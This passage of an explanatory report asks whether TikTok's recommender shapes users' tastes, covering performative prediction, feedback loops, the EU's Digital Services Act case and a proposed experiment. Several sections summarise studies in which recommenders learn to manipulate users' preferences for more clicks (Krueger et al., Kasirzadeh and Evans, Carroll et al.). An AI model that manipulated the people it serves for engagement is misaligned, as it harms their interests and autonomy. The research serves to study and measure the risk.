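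A viewing history is also an incomplete record of the recommender's choices. It omits the thousands of candidates that the system scored but didn't show, so it can't show whether a topic disappeared because its ranking fell or because nobody uploaded anything good. Each entry is only a time and a link, so researchers can't readily tell a video that the feed selected from one that the user searched for or opened from a friend's message.

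The hardest problem is telling whether the feed created Russell's interest in ADHD or responded to it. The number of ADHD videos she watched and the number the feed showed her rose together. She might have developed the interest anyway after recognising herself in the first few videos, and her history would look much the same.

Researchers could separate the two with an experiment that uses a browser extension like Masood's. They could hide one topic from a random half of volunteers for a month, then restore it and check whether that half had become less inclined to watch it than the others. If so, the earlier recommendations had changed what people wanted. None of these studies ran such a test.

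## How a system that predicts one step ahead can change its users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks social media algorithms create interests as well as respond to them. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) quotes his book *Human Compatible*, in which he says that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just show people what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said in his BBC Reith Lectures that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

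Whether an algorithm can learn to make its users more predictable depends on how engineers train it. A model trained only to predict a user's next reaction is not rewarded for making that user easier to predict next week. It can still change its users, but Russell's claim holds only if some part of the training process favours models for the changes they cause.

### When predictions change the data

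*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a mathematical framework for models that influence what they predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the penalty on one piece of data, z. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

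θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is at an optimal point if no other model would have a lower average penalty when each is judged on the data it would produce. Retraining compares models on the same users, but the optimal point also depends on how each model would change them.

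Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for a feed with equal numbers of football and cooking clips. Suppose the model predicts that a user will finish a football clip with probability 0.5 + θ and a cooking clip with probability 0.5 − θ. The true chances are 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.3θ) and 0.5 − (0.1 + 0.3θ). The 0.1 is the user's original preference for football, and 0.3θ is the effect of the model's predictions on that preference. The penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a finished clip and 0 otherwise.

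If θ starts at 0, the first retraining raises it to 0.1. This strengthens the user's preference, so the next two rounds raise θ to 0.13 and 0.139, and it settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143. The optimal value is 0.1/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.25.

| | θ | Predicted chance of finishing football | Actual chance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| Stable point | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
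| Optimal point | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

At the optimal point, the model overstates the user's liking for football. The overstatement strengthens the preference, and someone with strong preferences is easier to predict. This is Russell's mechanism on a small scale. Ordinary retraining doesn't reach this point, because any higher θ fits the data available at the stable point less well. But even at the stable point, the user likes football more than before, though nothing in the training favoured that change.

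Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the penalty, so a high γ means that the penalty rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the penalty can change as the parameters or data change.

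Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If γ is 1, β is 4 and ε is 0.2, the factor is 0.8, and ten rounds leave no more than 11% of the original distance. If ε is 0.3, the factor is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer applies.

In one of the paper's examples of failure, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and always 1 if it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. People who tired of a topic whenever the feed promoted it, and missed it whenever it disappeared, would produce a similar cycle. Deploying updates too soon can also hamper convergence, according to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020).

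Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together when ε is small, because a model can't gain much by changing people who hardly respond to it.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) names recommender systems as a natural case of this kind of retraining, but the 2020 guarantee doesn't apply directly to TikTok. It requires a strongly convex loss function, and the loss functions used to train large neural networks aren't strongly convex. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before it. But someone's tastes may be different after a year of watching football clips than after a week.

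### Interests that grow with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interests build up over time. A user's interest in an item is a number, and the function from the embedding example converts it into the chance of a click. A click changes the interest by a small step, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

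If clicks raise interest, the process reinforces itself. At an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so the interest rises on 73% of showings and falls on the other 27%. At −1, the percentages are reversed. An interest near zero moves up and down at random until it is far enough from zero, and then it tends to keep moving in the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that an interest goes to an extreme and stays there under conditions they describe as mild. The steps must be limited in size, and once the interest is far enough from the middle, it must move outwards on average by at least some fixed amount.

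The second condition rules out boredom, where people who have watched a lot of football start to want less of it and their interest moves back towards neutral. The simulation includes items like this, because its steps range from −0.01 to 0.01 and a negative step means that a click lowers the interest. The paper says that every interest in the simulation goes to an extreme, but its theorem doesn't cover the items with negative steps, which tend to return to neutral. The scale also exaggerates later growth in an interest, because at an interest of 5 the chance of a click is already 99.3% and further growth barely changes what the user does.

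The researchers then compared recommenders that each showed five of 100 items at a time. One knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the five items that best matched them. It pushed interests to extremes faster than two systems that learned from clicks and explored as they went, and much faster than one that chose at random. It considered only the user's next reaction, so in this model a system can change its users faster by predicting better, even with no incentive to change them. But small errors in its predictions sped up the change by leading it to items whose appeal grew faster with each click, while larger errors slowed the change down.

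A steady supply of new items also helps, because an interest can't grow forever if the user sees the item only a limited number of times. When the stock of items grew in proportion to time, the two exploring systems and the random one stopped driving interests to extremes, but the system with exact knowledge still did. TikTok receives a vast number of new videos, but this protects users less if their interest is in a theme, such as sadness, because another sad video may not count as a new item even if it was just uploaded.

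### How selection can reward changing the user

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how a myopic learner can acquire the incentive that Russell describes. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A learner could improve its results by causing such a shift, but this incentive is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist. Myopic training usually hides the incentive because the benefit comes too late to count towards the training objective.

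One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current move but takes a full point off the next one. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per move, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The names are confusing because the researchers want a myopic learner to defect. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to improve the situation later, as a recommender might do by showing a less appealing video that changes what the user will want.

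Learners trained only on their immediate reward almost always learned to defect. Population-based training adds an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. With this loop and a large population, many learners cooperated. Each learner's own training still pushed it towards defecting. But when the outer loop compared scores, a learner that had been cooperating scored 0 and a constant defector scored −0.5, so the loop copied the cooperator.

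A myopic learner can also fail the test without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs even though it ignored future rewards. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point. The algorithm tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards are higher. It then attributed the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

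Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected among 20 recommenders based on how accurately they predicted clicks. With the loop, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster towards a single type. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the loop caused more change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change in users, so only the extra change with the loop is evidence of the effect of selection.

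The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward to improve one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the first. In the game, swapping usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without the outer loop, but cooperation stayed as high as 20% in one setting with only ten learners. Swapping did not work in the news simulation. The researchers think this is because the groups of users became so different that the best recommendations for one group were no longer the best for another.

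A company that chooses ranking weights by their effect on retention is also running an outer loop around a model that predicts one step ahead. If one version changes its test users in ways that make them easier to retain, that version does better in the test and is more likely to be chosen. This selection effect is probably weaker than in the simulation, because A/B tests compare a limited number of versions over weeks, while population-based training copied all of a recommender's parameters every ten steps.

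### Training over a longer horizon

Reinforcement learning can train a recommender to maximise the sum of its future rewards, and changing the user can increase that sum even without an outer loop. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a test for whether a system does this. A system exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

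Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommends 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side gradually makes users click more on their own side's posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media but simplified it heavily.

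For most of the first quarter of the session, the trained system tested left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and it later gained clicks from their stronger preference for the left. It tampered with every type of user except centrists.

Suppose one right-wing post raises a user's chance of clicking on each later left-wing post from 40% to 42%. Showing it instead of a left-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks now. This is worthwhile with 20 left-wing posts still to come, when it gains 0.4 expected clicks later, but not with only ten, when it gains 0.2. A myopic system would never show the right-wing post for this purpose.

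Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared myopic and long-horizon training on the same simulated users. These users choose more consistently when they have certain preferences, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving them there. The researchers measured engagement in the usual way, then recalculated it as if users had kept their initial preferences, and again using the "natural" preferences they would have developed from random recommendations:

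| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less. The last column shows a long-horizon system that was also rewarded during training for satisfying users' initial and natural preferences. This lowered engagement somewhat, but made the recommendations score far higher on both sets of preferences.

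Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation, and they say that not every real setting will. Their comparison still suggests that Russell's claim doesn't apply to every system that seeks clicks. Long-horizon training or selection among models can teach a system to make users more predictable. Myopic training can also make users more predictable as a side effect, but it doesn't normally favour the models that do this most.

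### Evidence from real users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders shift users' preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways in practice. Experiments since then have mostly measured political attitudes or immediate choices, which are easier to observe than lasting changes in taste.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and manipulated its recommendations to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering a survey about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their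 attitudes. This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect. It is weaker evidence about small effects that build up over months, or about people's appetite for a kind of video, which may change more easily than a political opinion.

Research on what people watch also suggests that users' own choices matter a great deal. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who worked on another study, as saying that people who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. But earlier recommendations may have helped form those viewing habits.

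An experiment on X during the 2024 US election found that changing how much hostile political content people saw had a measurable effect on polarisation, according to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain. The expert contrasts this with earlier experiments that changed only the political leaning of the content, which often had little effect. The expert also warns that the researchers measured short-term effects at the most heated stage of the campaign.

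*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix. Netflix showed each of eight groups, with about a million users each, more titles from one category, such as unscripted programmes, and fewer from the others. The aim was to measure how recommendations shift people's choices between titles, not whether their tastes changed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment that followed users during and after a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. People's responses became training data, the recommender changed how much of each category it showed them, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this mainly to the recommender's learning rather than to persuasion, and suggests that such campaigns could reveal interests that a system had missed.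 A person's behaviour can therefore change for a long time because the system has learned something about them, even if their tastes stay the same.

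## Whether minute-scale updates make the system a stronger optimizer

Updating every minute could make the feed a stronger optimizer in three ways. It could follow a user's existing interests more closely, speed up the feedback loop between recommendations and interests, or start choosing recommendations that give up a reaction now to get more of them later. Each needs its own evidence, because faster updates could improve predictions of a user's interests without changing those interests.

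### Following the user's interests

Fresher parameters do predict reactions better, though in Monolith's replay almost all of the gain came from updating every hour. How much freshness helps also depends on what the model predicts. *PinnerFormer* (2022) compares two ways of training Pinterest's user-embedding model. One version learned to predict a user's next action, the other all of the user's positive actions over the following weeks. When the embeddings were refreshed less often, the next-action version lost 13.9% of its performance and the longer-range version lost 8.3%. The embeddings are computed from the user's action history, so the comparison concerns fresh inputs, not online training. But it suggests that a myopic recommender benefits more from speed, because the next reaction depends on passing moods that matter less over several weeks.

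Other companies have also moved to very fast updates. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes cutting the update delay from 3–6 hours to about one minute. The engineers found that the embeddings of individual items can gain a lot from immediate updates, while dense parameters can be tens of minutes old without any loss. They say freshness significantly improves engagement but give no figures. Yu and colleagues cite an industry study in which delays of more than five minutes measurably reduced engagement.

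Very fast updates can also make predictions worse. Sima, Fu and colleagues (2022) describe Ekko, a system at the Chinese company Tencent that delivers new parameters in 2.4 seconds and serves more than a billion users a day. They warn that updates based on a few seconds or minutes of data are often noisy, which can reduce accuracy. Ekko therefore gives a small share of users a baseline model, compares the main model with it, and restores earlier parameters if the main model gets worse.

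### Speeding up the loop

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that the variety of what each person consumed shrank over time with every recommender and dataset in the study, as long as people's reliance on recommendations stayed constant. Faster updates could speed up this narrowing. An invented example shows how much difference the schedule alone can make:

- A user watches 60 videos a day.
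- The share of videos on one topic equals the system's latest estimate of the user's interest, which starts at 10%.
- Each video on the topic raises the user's interest by a fixed step, and every update measures the new interest exactly.

With a step of 0.1 percentage points, the first day's six topic videos raise interest to 10.6%. If the system updates once a day, the second day's feed has slightly more than six topic videos, so interest grows by 6% each day. If the system updates after every ten videos, interest grows by 1% each time, six times a day. The general formula is:

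Interest after n updates = 10% × (1 + videos between updates × step)ⁿ

| Step per topic video | Time | Daily updates | Updates every ten videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 30 days | 57.4% | 60.0% |
| 1 point | 1 day | 16.0% | 17.7% |
| 1 point | 3 days | 41.0% | 55.6% |

Frequent updates work like frequent compounding on a savings account. With the small step, they make little difference, and the feed with daily updates passes 60% only one day after the feed with more frequent updates. Even updating after every video would bring the 30-day figure to only 60.4%. The schedule matters more when a person changes a lot between daily updates, as with the larger step.

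Heavy use has a similar effect. The users in Masood and colleagues' study watched about 330 videos a day. At that rate, even the small step gives 41.6% after five days with daily updates and 51.6% with updates every ten videos. Fast updates could therefore make little difference to most users but a substantial difference to those who watch the most.

The example leaves out boredom, which can reverse the result. Suppose each video on the topic lowers the user's interest in it by one point. After a day, interest falls to 4.0% with daily updates but only to 5.3% with updates every ten videos, because the faster system detects the drop in interest sooner and shows fewer of the videos. Faster updates could therefore wear out users' interests less.

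Estimates also contain errors. When a topic makes up 10% of videos, a random run of ten includes none on that topic 35% of the time, so a system that relied on those ten alone would often misjudge the user's interest. Such errors don't necessarily stop the loop. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) finds, in theory and in an experiment, that random noise in users' interests does not prevent a loop if the noise averages to zero.

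The largest omission is real-time inputs. If they measured the user's current interest exactly, updating after every swipe, the one-point step would bring interest to 18.2% by the end of the first day on either schedule, and faster parameter updates would add nothing.

### What can change within minutes

*Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) explains that some models must retrain a user's embedding to account for each new action, while others calculate it from past behaviour and need no retraining. Large video services can combine the two approaches, and TikTok's feed probably falls somewhere between them. Drawing on industry experience, Wang (2023) writes in *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* that with online training, both the embedding and the list of recent items reflect a user's latest interests. Fast parameter updates therefore partly duplicate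 information the model already has from that list.

*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) concludes that regularly retraining a model matters much more than constantly refreshing its user embeddings, which are its record of each user. The model lost 3.40 points of its gain when its parameters were six months old, far more than it lost when the embeddings lagged behind users' behaviour. But a test with six-month-old parameters can't show whether updating them every minute is better than updating them every night.

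Because Monolith transfers the dense weights only once a day, fast updates can compound changes in individual embeddings during a session, but not in the network's general rules. If the system learns one evening that people who finish three sad videos are likely to finish a fourth, most of that learning won't affect recommendations until the next daily transfer.

Fast updates can also help the system use a new trend across many users at once. Suppose 20,000 people watch a new clip in its first ten minutes, and football fans finish it unusually often. Once the clip's embedding reflects this, the system can show it to millions of other football fans, even if nothing about those fans has changed. Daily updates could miss a short trend. Meta gives the example of people watching a live match who see other fans' posts about an exciting moment right away instead of hours later.

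The single-user example doesn't show this effect, which may be the main benefit of fast updates. The effect increases the system's influence over what large numbers of people watch at the same time, and it works equally well for harmful trends and football clips. Whether it also changes people's lasting interests is a separate question. Giving the model a live count of how many viewers finish each video could produce part of the same effect without online training.

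### Why speed alone doesn't create planning

Training on users' next reactions gives a video no credit for what it leads the user to do later, and training every minute instead of every night doesn't change this. Planning would still require long-horizon training or selection among models.

A company's A/B tests can act as a selection loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, and managers can use them to test the synchronisation interval. If one-minute updates strengthen habits and so make people more likely to return, the faster schedule will win the test even if nobody at the company knows why. The company would then have selected the faster schedule for its long-term effect, although the model would still predict only the next reaction.

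Faster updates could also weaken this selection, because online training makes each test more expensive. Wang calculates that comparing four new models with a baseline and a holdout (a model kept for long-term comparison) requires six separate training clusters. He advises companies to adopt online training only once their models are hard to improve in other ways.

### Who adapts to whom

Theory also suggests that updating faster may reduce a system's ability to lead. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a model. The paper finds that when the model updates much faster than people adapt, the people become the leaders and the model becomes the follower.

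Their example is a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. An email designed to beat the current filter may not beat the next one, so spammers do best by choosing emails that will still work after the filter has retrained on them. If the filter stayed fixed for months, the spammers would adapt to it instead, and the company could choose a filter with their response in mind.

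Following can be better for both sides. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts an outcome from a feature that people can inflate up to some limit. In the simplest case, if people inflate the feature by μ and the model then adapts, they raise their predicted outcome by μ/(1 + μ²). This gain is largest at μ = 1, because the model gives less weight to a more inflated feature. With a limit of 2, the results are:

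| | Model leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in predicted outcome | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model's average loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the model leads, people treat it as fixed and inflate the feature as far as they can, so the model discounts the feature heavily in advance. When people lead, they hold back because they know the model will react.

These results assume that people learn from experience to choose about as well as the best fixed strategy would, taking the model's reaction into account. Some viewers think ahead like this, for example by skipping an enjoyable video because watching it would bring ten more. But most swipes are not attempts to influence the feed, and the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would never attempt this. A viewer who moves first without thinking ahead has little control over what the model shows next. The theory also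 assumes that people change only how they appear to the model, whereas watching videos may change what they want.

Creators fit the theory better because they study what gets views and change their videos over days or weeks, while the embeddings adapt within minutes. Creators therefore lead with respect to the embeddings, but not the weights in the ranking formula, which the company can keep fixed long enough for creators to respond and can choose with that response in mind.

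Zrnic and colleagues also describe how a slower decision-maker can learn to lead by making a small random change to the model, waiting for people to adapt, measuring the result, and adjusting the model accordingly. This closely resembles a month-long A/B test of ranking weights. If the comparison holds, the company's slow experiments are better suited to steering people than the model's minute-scale updates.

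### Updating at once or waiting

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, examines how often engineers should release a model that changes its own training data. Engineers can release the model after every training example (greedy deployment) or train it on many examples before each release (lazy deployment). Both methods can reach a stable point.

Greedy deployment works better when people respond weakly to the model, and lazy deployment works better when they respond strongly. The guarantee for greedy deployment depends on γ − εβ, where γ and β describe the shape of the training penalty and ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. With γ at 1 and β at 4, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers γ − εβ from 0.8 to 0.2. Over many steps, the bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the square of γ − εβ, so reaching the same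 bound can take about 16 times as many examples. With lazy deployment, the data stay the same between releases, so training can settle on the best model for those data before the next release changes them.

Simulations gave similar results. In a credit-scoring example, greedy deployment was better when applicants could barely change their data, and lazy deployment was much better when they could change it a lot. If the same were true of a video feed, minute-scale updates would work best where they influenced users least. Where they influenced users strongly, the system could keep adjusting to changes it had caused.

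Whether TikTok's updates are closer to greedy or lazy deployment depends on which parameters are considered. A popular feed collects an enormous number of reactions between transfers, so even a one-minute interval is lazy for the model as a whole. The dense weights follow an even lazier schedule, since a full day of data from all users accumulates between transfers. For one user's embedding, a minute may contain only a few reactions, which is close to greedy deployment.

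The theory also assumes a strongly convex penalty and users unaffected by earlier models, the same two assumptions that keep Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee from applying directly to TikTok. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to data that also change over time. Its guarantee for greedy deployment requires the stable point to move less and less, which seems unlikely on an app where new trends keep arriving.

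Even if the assumptions held, reaching a stable point sooner would mean only that the model predicts well on the data it helps to produce. It might do so by learning what people already like or by changing what they like.

### The arguments for and against

The best argument that minute-scale updates strengthen the system is that people are sometimes easy to influence for short periods. Someone may spend the evening after a breakup watching sad videos and feel better the next day. A system that trains overnight would respond mainly after the mood had passed, while a faster one could adjust that person's embedding during the same session. It could also use what other people in a similar mood had watched in the last hour. Heavy users would be the most exposed, because they watch more videos between nightly updates. On this view, an average gain in AUC understates the effect, because it also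 includes the many evenings when a model updated nightly would have done just as well.

The best argument against minute-scale updates making the system a stronger optimizer is that real-time inputs already provide most of the adaptation to users' recent behavior. Pinterest's feed, for example, narrowed in response to recent actions even though its model's parameters changed only twice a week. Updating embeddings every few minutes adds some accuracy, especially for new videos, but the parameters that determine how the model uses those embeddings change daily, and the company's goals change even more slowly. If people's tastes also change slowly, the feedback loop between users and recommendations reaches almost the same point whether updates are fast or slow.

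The evidence fits the second argument better for most users and most topics. It doesn't rule out the first argument for heavy users during intense sessions, because the published tests measure predictions and average engagement, not effects on these users specifically. There is a better case for a stronger effect across the whole population, because new videos depend most on fresh embeddings and each video's embedding affects every user who might see it.

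### An experiment that could settle it

For three months, TikTok could randomly assign users to receive new embeddings every minute, every hour or once a day. All three groups would need the same real-time inputs, candidate videos, ranking weights and daily transfer of dense weights. Otherwise, something other than the synchronisation interval might cause a difference between the groups.

One training system could supply all three groups, since they differ only in when they receive the parameters. But each group's model would then learn from the other groups' data. If the one-minute group discovered a trend on Monday morning, its reactions would improve the embeddings that the daily group received that night. The daily schedule would look better than it would on its own, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of faster updates.

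Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and found it in a large test on a global recommender. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a similar case, in which one group engages more with recent content and the other group's algorithm also trains on the resulting data about that content.

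Brennan and colleagues examine three remedies: assigning whole clusters instead of individuals, training each algorithm only on its own group's data, and dividing the items as well as the users. All three reduced the bias in simulations but caused other problems. For example, separating the training data leaves each algorithm with less to learn from. For TikTok, a good compromise might be to assign whole language regions to each schedule and give each group a separate training system. Trends would then spread less between groups, though the experiment would need many regions to balance out the differences between regions.

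The researchers should choose each user's main topic before the test begins, then track its share of the feed. A rising share wouldn't show whether the user had changed or the system had got better at finding the topic. To separate the two, TikTok could fill one in every 50 places in the feed with a video drawn at random from a pool shared by all groups. Someone who watches 60 videos a day would see about 108 of these in 90 days. Comparing the groups' reactions to them would reveal differences in taste that don't depend on how well each system chooses videos.

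To measure retention, the researchers would need to count everyone they assigned, including those who quit. Wang explains why with LT7, a common measure of how many days a week an active user opens the app. Suppose 50 people open it daily and another 50 once a week. On an average day, the mean LT7 among those using the app is 6.25. If all the weekly users leave, the mean rises to 7, even though the app has lost half its users.

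The last measure is whether users later think their viewing was worth the time. Researchers could ask random samples of users the next day and again after three months. They should also ask before the experiment how much of each topic people want, because someone whose tastes have changed may approve of a feed they would once have rejected. After the three months, researchers should put all groups on the same schedule for several weeks, then show another round of random videos to see whether any differences last.

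| One-minute group compared with daily group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Main topic takes up more of the feed, but reactions to random videos are the same | The system follows existing interests better |
| Users finish more random videos on their main topic, even weeks after the schedules become the same | Faster updates strengthened the feedback loop |
| Retention is higher, but users' later judgement of the feed is worse | Faster updates raised engagement at users' expense |
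| No detectable difference on any measure | Real-time inputs already provide most of the effect, or tastes change too slowly for the interval to matter |

None of these results would be evidence of planning, because all three groups' models would still train on the next reaction.

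## The European Union's case against TikTok's design

Only TikTok could run the experiment described above, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can demand internal data that outside researchers don't get. It has been investigating TikTok since 19 February 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. In November 2026 it accused the company of running a feed that draws people into rabbit holes, and suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos.

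### What the law requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about four times as many. Four articles matter most for the design of its feed:

| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in its terms of service, including why some count for more than others, and any options for changing them |
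| 34 | Assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, including risks to minors and to mental wellbeing |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

Article 27 does not expressly require numbers. TikTok tells users which signals are strong and which are weak, but not how many seconds of viewing a like is worth.

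Under Articles 34 and 35, the company identifies the risks and chooses its own remedies, and the Commission then judges whether it did both properly. The articles don't ban any particular feature. Article 35 lists possible remedies, including changing a service's design, and testing and adapting its recommender.

To comply with Article 38, TikTok lets users in the EU switch off personalisation. The For You feed then shows videos that are popular in their area and around the world. EU officials have said that only 0.2% of users choose this feed. If that share applies to all 189 million monthly users, it comes to about 380,000 people.

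The low figure doesn't show that everyone else is happy with the personalised feed. Many people may not know about the setting, and others may find a feed of generally popular videos dull. The setting is also all-or-nothing, so someone who wants recipes but no weight-loss videos has to give up the personalised recipes too.

### TikTok Lite and the smaller cases

The Commission's quickest success was against TikTok Lite, a version of the app for slower phones and connections. In April 2024, TikTok launched it in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

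The DSA requires a risk assessment before the launch of any feature likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. The Commission opened a separate case on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without this assessment, despite the danger of addiction, especially for children. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. It then promised to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU and not to launch a replacement that would get around this commitment. On 5 August the Commission made these commitments binding, so breaking them would itself breach the DSA.

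The case over the rewards programme took 105 days, but TikTok could remove that programme without changing the rest of the app, which it can't do with the For You feed.

The investigation also covered researchers' access to public data and advertising transparency, which have less to do with the feed. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission issued preliminary findings on data access in October 2025, and TikTok settled the advertising part with binding commitments that December.

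### Addictive design

The European Commission opened proceedings in February 2024 that covered both addictive design and rabbit holes, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. It dealt with addictive design first, publishing preliminary findings on 6 February 2026 against infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender.

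The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok's design features encourage people to keep scrolling and put their brains into "autopilot mode" by constantly "rewarding" them with new videos. It says research suggests this can lead to compulsive behaviour. Autopilot mode resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which moves on to the next video without making a decision. The Commission also found that TikTok's risk assessment had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

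The Commission considered TikTok's remedies too weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender.

The Commission based these views on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Its summary contains no figures from the internal data, so outsiders can't check how weak the tools are. The best public evidence comes from the American lawsuits. In TikTok's own test, a 60-minute reminder cut teenagers' average use by only a minute and a half.

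At the announcement, a European Commission spokesperson said that TikTok is by far the most used platform after midnight among children aged 13 to 18, and that 7% of those aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. These figures show heavy use by a minority, but not how much of that use TikTok's design causes. According to the transcript, the spokesperson also said that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users are children. This can't be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18.

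TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Addictive TikTok charged with breaching EU rules* (2026), and said it would take whatever steps it needed to challenge them.

### Minors' accounts

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 24 July 2026 concern videos that minors post, so they affect which videos can enter the feed more than how TikTok ranks them. *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) bases the case on TikTok's account settings. Minors can make their accounts public, which may let anyone see their videos, even without a TikTok account. TikTok can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user through the For You feed.

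The Commission wants minors' videos, even those on public accounts, to be visible by default only to followers the minor has accepted. Older minors could still choose a wider audience on TikTok, but they could not make their videos visible outside the platform. The Commission also wants TikTok to stop recommending any minor's videos in the For You feed.

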